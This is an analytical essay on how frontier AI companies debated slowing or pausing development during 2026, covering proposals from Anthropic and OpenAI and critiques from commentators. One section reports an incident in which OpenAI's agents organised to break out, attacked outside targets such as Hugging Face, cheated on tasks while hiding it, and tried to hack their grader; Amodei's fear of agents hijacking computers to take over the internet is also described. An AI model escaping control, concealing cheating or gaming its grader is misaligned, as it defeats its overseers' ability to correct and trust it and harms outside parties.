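Anthropic introduced some safeguards that didn't depend on anyone else or require it to stop training. In May 2025 it activated stricter protections against people trying to make chemical and biological weapons, including software that scans a model's inputs and outputs and blocks anything dangerous. It has kept these protections and says it was able to introduce them alone at a reasonable cost. It also committed to publishing a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

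### The breakout at OpenAI

*Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (Irish Times, June 2026) reported that Anthropic wanted developers to establish a way to slow down or pause if AI systems began improving themselves faster than society could manage. The company again warned that a slowdown by one developer could backfire if less cautious ones carried on.

The following month OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped. They had organised themselves to break out, and one of their targets was Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Martin writes in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, that the agents were trying to cheat on tasks OpenAI had given them, and that they hid this. Some of their targets were unrelated to those tasks. Individual agents sacrificed themselves to help the group, and the agents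 also tried to hack the program that graded their work.

OpenAI paused training after an incident that hurt nobody and did little damage. Its competitors continued, and OpenAI did not ask them to stop. The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research published an investigation of the incident in August.

*Pacing the Frontier*, the industry employees' open letter calling for an international framework, also appeared that summer. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argued that it would be useful for America to begin slowing down by itself. Chinese companies train their models partly on the outputs of American ones and may steal American algorithms, so a slower American industry would give them less to copy. If that is right, an American slowdown would shrink the country's lead less than people who favour racing suppose.

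In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The Center for AI Safety reported in its newsletter that Coxon thought neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger echoed the warning but stayed in his job.

### What Amodei offered to do alone

Days later, Dario Amodei published his call for a slowdown, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Second, the breakout had convinced him that agents as misaligned as OpenAI's, but more capable, could cause a catastrophe. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of such agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. Anthropic had had similar but less severe incidents,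 and he thought every leading developer should act as if the breakout had happened to it.

He made three proposals:

- Each leading developer should let outside evaluators work inside the company, with access like an employee's, to check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Developers in democratic countries should agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
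- The United States and other democracies should try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify that those governments are complying.

Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators immediately, regardless of what other companies did. Amodei left limits on progress to depend on coordination between companies, and noted that they would need government support for some of that coordination because of legal obstacles.

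Outside evaluators may be a nuisance and might leak secrets, but they needn't delay a company's next model by much, whereas a limit on progress is meant to delay it. Amodei writes that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". So Anthropic accepted outside evaluators on its own, but asked other developers to join it before limiting progress. Rivals would want proof that Anthropic was keeping to a limit, and evaluators who already worked there could provide it. Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

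He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. It would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, so he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is a good reason to wait longer now than in 2023, provided researchers get results in the extra time.

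Within a day, the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed with him. Altman also said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's IPO, which was a real sacrifice if he meant it. Martin and Axios both thought the companies were still in a prisoner's dilemma. A fall in AI shares that week also reminded the companies what their investors wanted.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questioned whether the industry should police itself at all, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell its shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. If every company slows down equally, the leader stays in front, which is a fair reason to want somebody other than Anthropic to design the limits. Anthropic's advantage doesn't explain why the companies trailing it agreed so quickly, unless they expected nothing to come of it.

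Chinese state media called the proposal a plan to contain China, and could also point to Amodei's position on chips to support that claim. He wanted the United States to work with China on safety while continuing to restrict Chinese access to advanced chips, so Beijing would have had to slow down while its rival was also trying to hold it back. That autumn the two governments agreed on a channel for reporting serious incidents, but it doesn't require either of them to slow AI development.

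### What had happened by December

Anthropic began to publish information that would help outsiders judge how fast it is developing AI. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it allocates its computing power. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

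In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave an outside view of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the removals, and it listed what it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic said the removed information was confidential and could speed up other developers. That is a safety reason as well as a commercial one, but the removals leave the public to trust METR's judgement. Even the evidence METR saw often had several plausible interpretations.

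OpenAI made its own proposal that month. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a graph of how well OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 had predicted text during pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of writing. Researchers measure this with the loss. If p is the probability that the model gave to the piece of text that came next, the loss is the average of −ln p, and a lower loss is better. Many people prefer to quote perplexity, which is exp(loss). A model that always gave the right continuation a one in eight chance would have a loss of about 2.1 and a perplexity of 8, equivalent to guessing at random among eight options.

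Pachocki suggested that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each developer would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. This is closer to an engineering standard than anything else the companies proposed in 2026. A developer could keep this promise regardless of what its rivals had done, because the promise depends on the quality of the developer's own measurement tools.

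Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve as well. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea of shared measures and wrote that developers must avoid AI that improves itself without human oversight. He considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. So a company that stopped at the limit could go on making its models more capable without breaking its promise.

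Limiting computing power has a similar weakness. Kaplan reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the best in the world in some respects, took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Better algorithms had improved models more than extra computing power had in recent years, so a company that accepted a cap on its training runs could still make rapid progress.

At the end of November, Amodei (2026) turned to legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He asks for a law that would require developers to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to keep AI research from becoming fully automatic, and would pace the development of the most capable models. He writes that Anthropic has taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily and hopes to formalise them. He still calls a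 pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and because people would lose the benefits.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, called this a step in the right direction that didn't go far enough. Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so a domestic slowdown can't make the risk very small. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China proved determined to race, America would resume, but only as fast as it needed to stay ahead.

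Amodei defends being in front partly by saying that a leading company can move others towards better practices. He concedes in a footnote that a company that isn't leading can also do this, though less well. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely, responds to this point in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He argues that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards safety, and that it could do much of the good from second place. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes does the right thing when this sets it back in the near term, but says that at other times it doesn't.

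### Whether one company should stop

Some people thought safety-minded staff should quit. Digital Market Reports reported that David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left by early October, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio published "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies", an appeal to such staff.

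In a post called "Against SURA", short for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", the blogger Scott Alexander, whose readers include many people in AI safety, argued against the view that companies worried about AI should stop building it even if others continue. On the same view, worried employees should quit even if they work on safety at the best of the companies, and worried countries should restrict AI even if their rivals don't.

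*Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out Alexander's case before arguing against it. Alexander would like a worldwide pause, which he calls Plan A, but thinks it probably won't happen. If it doesn't, people will have to rely on what he calls Plan C, in which companies that take alignment seriously reach superintelligence first and make it safe. Plan C is more likely to fail if a careful company closes or loses its careful employees. Alexander therefore wants to campaign for a pause without weakening those companies.

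Mowshowitz accepts that Plan A may well fail, and considers this the best part of the argument, but he thinks reasonable forms of protest help either way and that people who resign and raise the alarm obviously have an effect. Coxon's resignation partly supports him. It received enormous attention, and Amodei's essay appeared within days, although Amodei says he wrote it because of the breakout and the acceleration of AI research. Hubinger's warning was also widely reported, even though he hadn't resigned.

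Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected to Plan C itself. *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) describes the plan as one in which the careful companies race to widen their lead, agree on a pause among themselves when AI is about to become dangerous, and work on safety until less careful companies have almost caught up. Buterin says this is effectively the same as what people who openly want America to dominate AI are planning, since both groups believe they are the good side and must therefore be first. The two plans would look alike to a rival, who can see how fast a company is moving but not what it intends to do with its lead.

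Alexander answered that he would always try to bargain first. In a passage quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause that the most safety-minded companies arrange among themselves. He accepts that the companies might fail to arrange it.

Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thought Alexander had argued against the weakest kind of pause. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that one leading company announce that it has stopped training more capable models, and possibly all research aimed at making them. To keep the staff involved, it would move them to safety work and to improving its existing products. It would invite others to join and help refine the terms. If nobody joined, it would resume training.

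The time limit greatly reduces the company's risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a joint slowdown would be worth 10 to the company, and that it would lose 1 from a short pause if nobody joined. The pause is worth trying if the chance that others will follow is above about 9 per cent. If the company instead shut down its research for good, and would lose 100 if nobody joined, that chance would have to be above about 91 per cent. Alexander's objection is strong against a permanent shutdown, but a company with a comfortable lead could risk a pause of a few months.

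Irving also disputes that a company would find it easier to promise a pause on condition that others pause too. To keep that promise, the company has to judge whether its rivals have really stopped, using evidence that may be ambiguous and that the rivals have reasons to manipulate. He doubts that companies tend to act on such evidence. A company that pauses first only has to define what stopping means for its own teams. Anthropic's policy has this difficulty, because its promises that depend on competitors apply only when it can be confident about what other developers are doing.

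A rival could keep working during Irving's pause instead of joining it. In a prisoner's dilemma it would, because it would gain several months and lose nothing. In a stag hunt it would prefer to join, if it believed that the pause would last as long as everyone kept to it. A company that paused would therefore learn something about which game it was playing, although a rival that didn't join might only doubt that the pause would last. Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude in 2022 was a pause of roughly this kind, and it ended after a competitor went ahead, but Anthropic hadn't announced it, so other companies couldn't have chosen to join.

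### Concession or self-preservation

One way to read this record is that developers treat safety measures that slow them down as concessions to their rivals. All three companies included provisions about competitors in their safety policies. Anthropic withdrew an unconditional promise because of a problem with rivals that it expected but had not yet faced. Amodei acted alone on evaluators but asked for coordination on speed. The other chief executives agreed with a proposal that would bind them only if it bound everyone. Anthropic then went ahead in November with the largest share sale in history, which gave it many more investors with an interest in its growth.

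It is hard to explain on this reading why OpenAI stopped training in July, since it lost time that its competitors didn't and had no promise from them in return. Altman's decision to put off selling shares doesn't fit well either. Nor does Pachocki's suggestion that companies adopt limits individually, though a suggestion is a much smaller sacrifice than a pause.

The other reading, which fits the timing better, is that developers slow down once the danger to themselves is plain. In February, Anthropic was loosening its commitments on the grounds that one company couldn't make the world safe. By September, it had seen the breakout and had milder incidents of its own, so experts could no longer dismiss the danger as theoretical, and Anthropic was asking for the whole industry to slow down.

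Amodei was already putting the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more before the breakout, and fear for his own safety hadn't stopped him from developing AI. After the breakout he wanted to slow the race, not end it, and he still made the most demanding restraint conditional on what other people did. The breakout frightened developers into talking about the problem, but it didn't persuade any of them to give up what they were racing to build.

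Whether a hazard is private or shared explains more of this than either reading does alone. OpenAI's misbehaving agents were mostly a private hazard, because OpenAI could end the danger by switching them off and would have faced lawsuits, and perhaps lost customers, if it had let them go on breaking into other companies. It stopped without waiting for anyone else. Superintelligence is a shared hazard, and every leading developer has asked for others to act on it too.

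A developer would face a harder test if its own next model looked too dangerous to finish while a rival was finishing a similar one. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. It would be hard to hold him to this, because a failed safety test can show that one model is dangerous but not that a safer one is impossible. A company under pressure could keep hoping that its next attempt would work.
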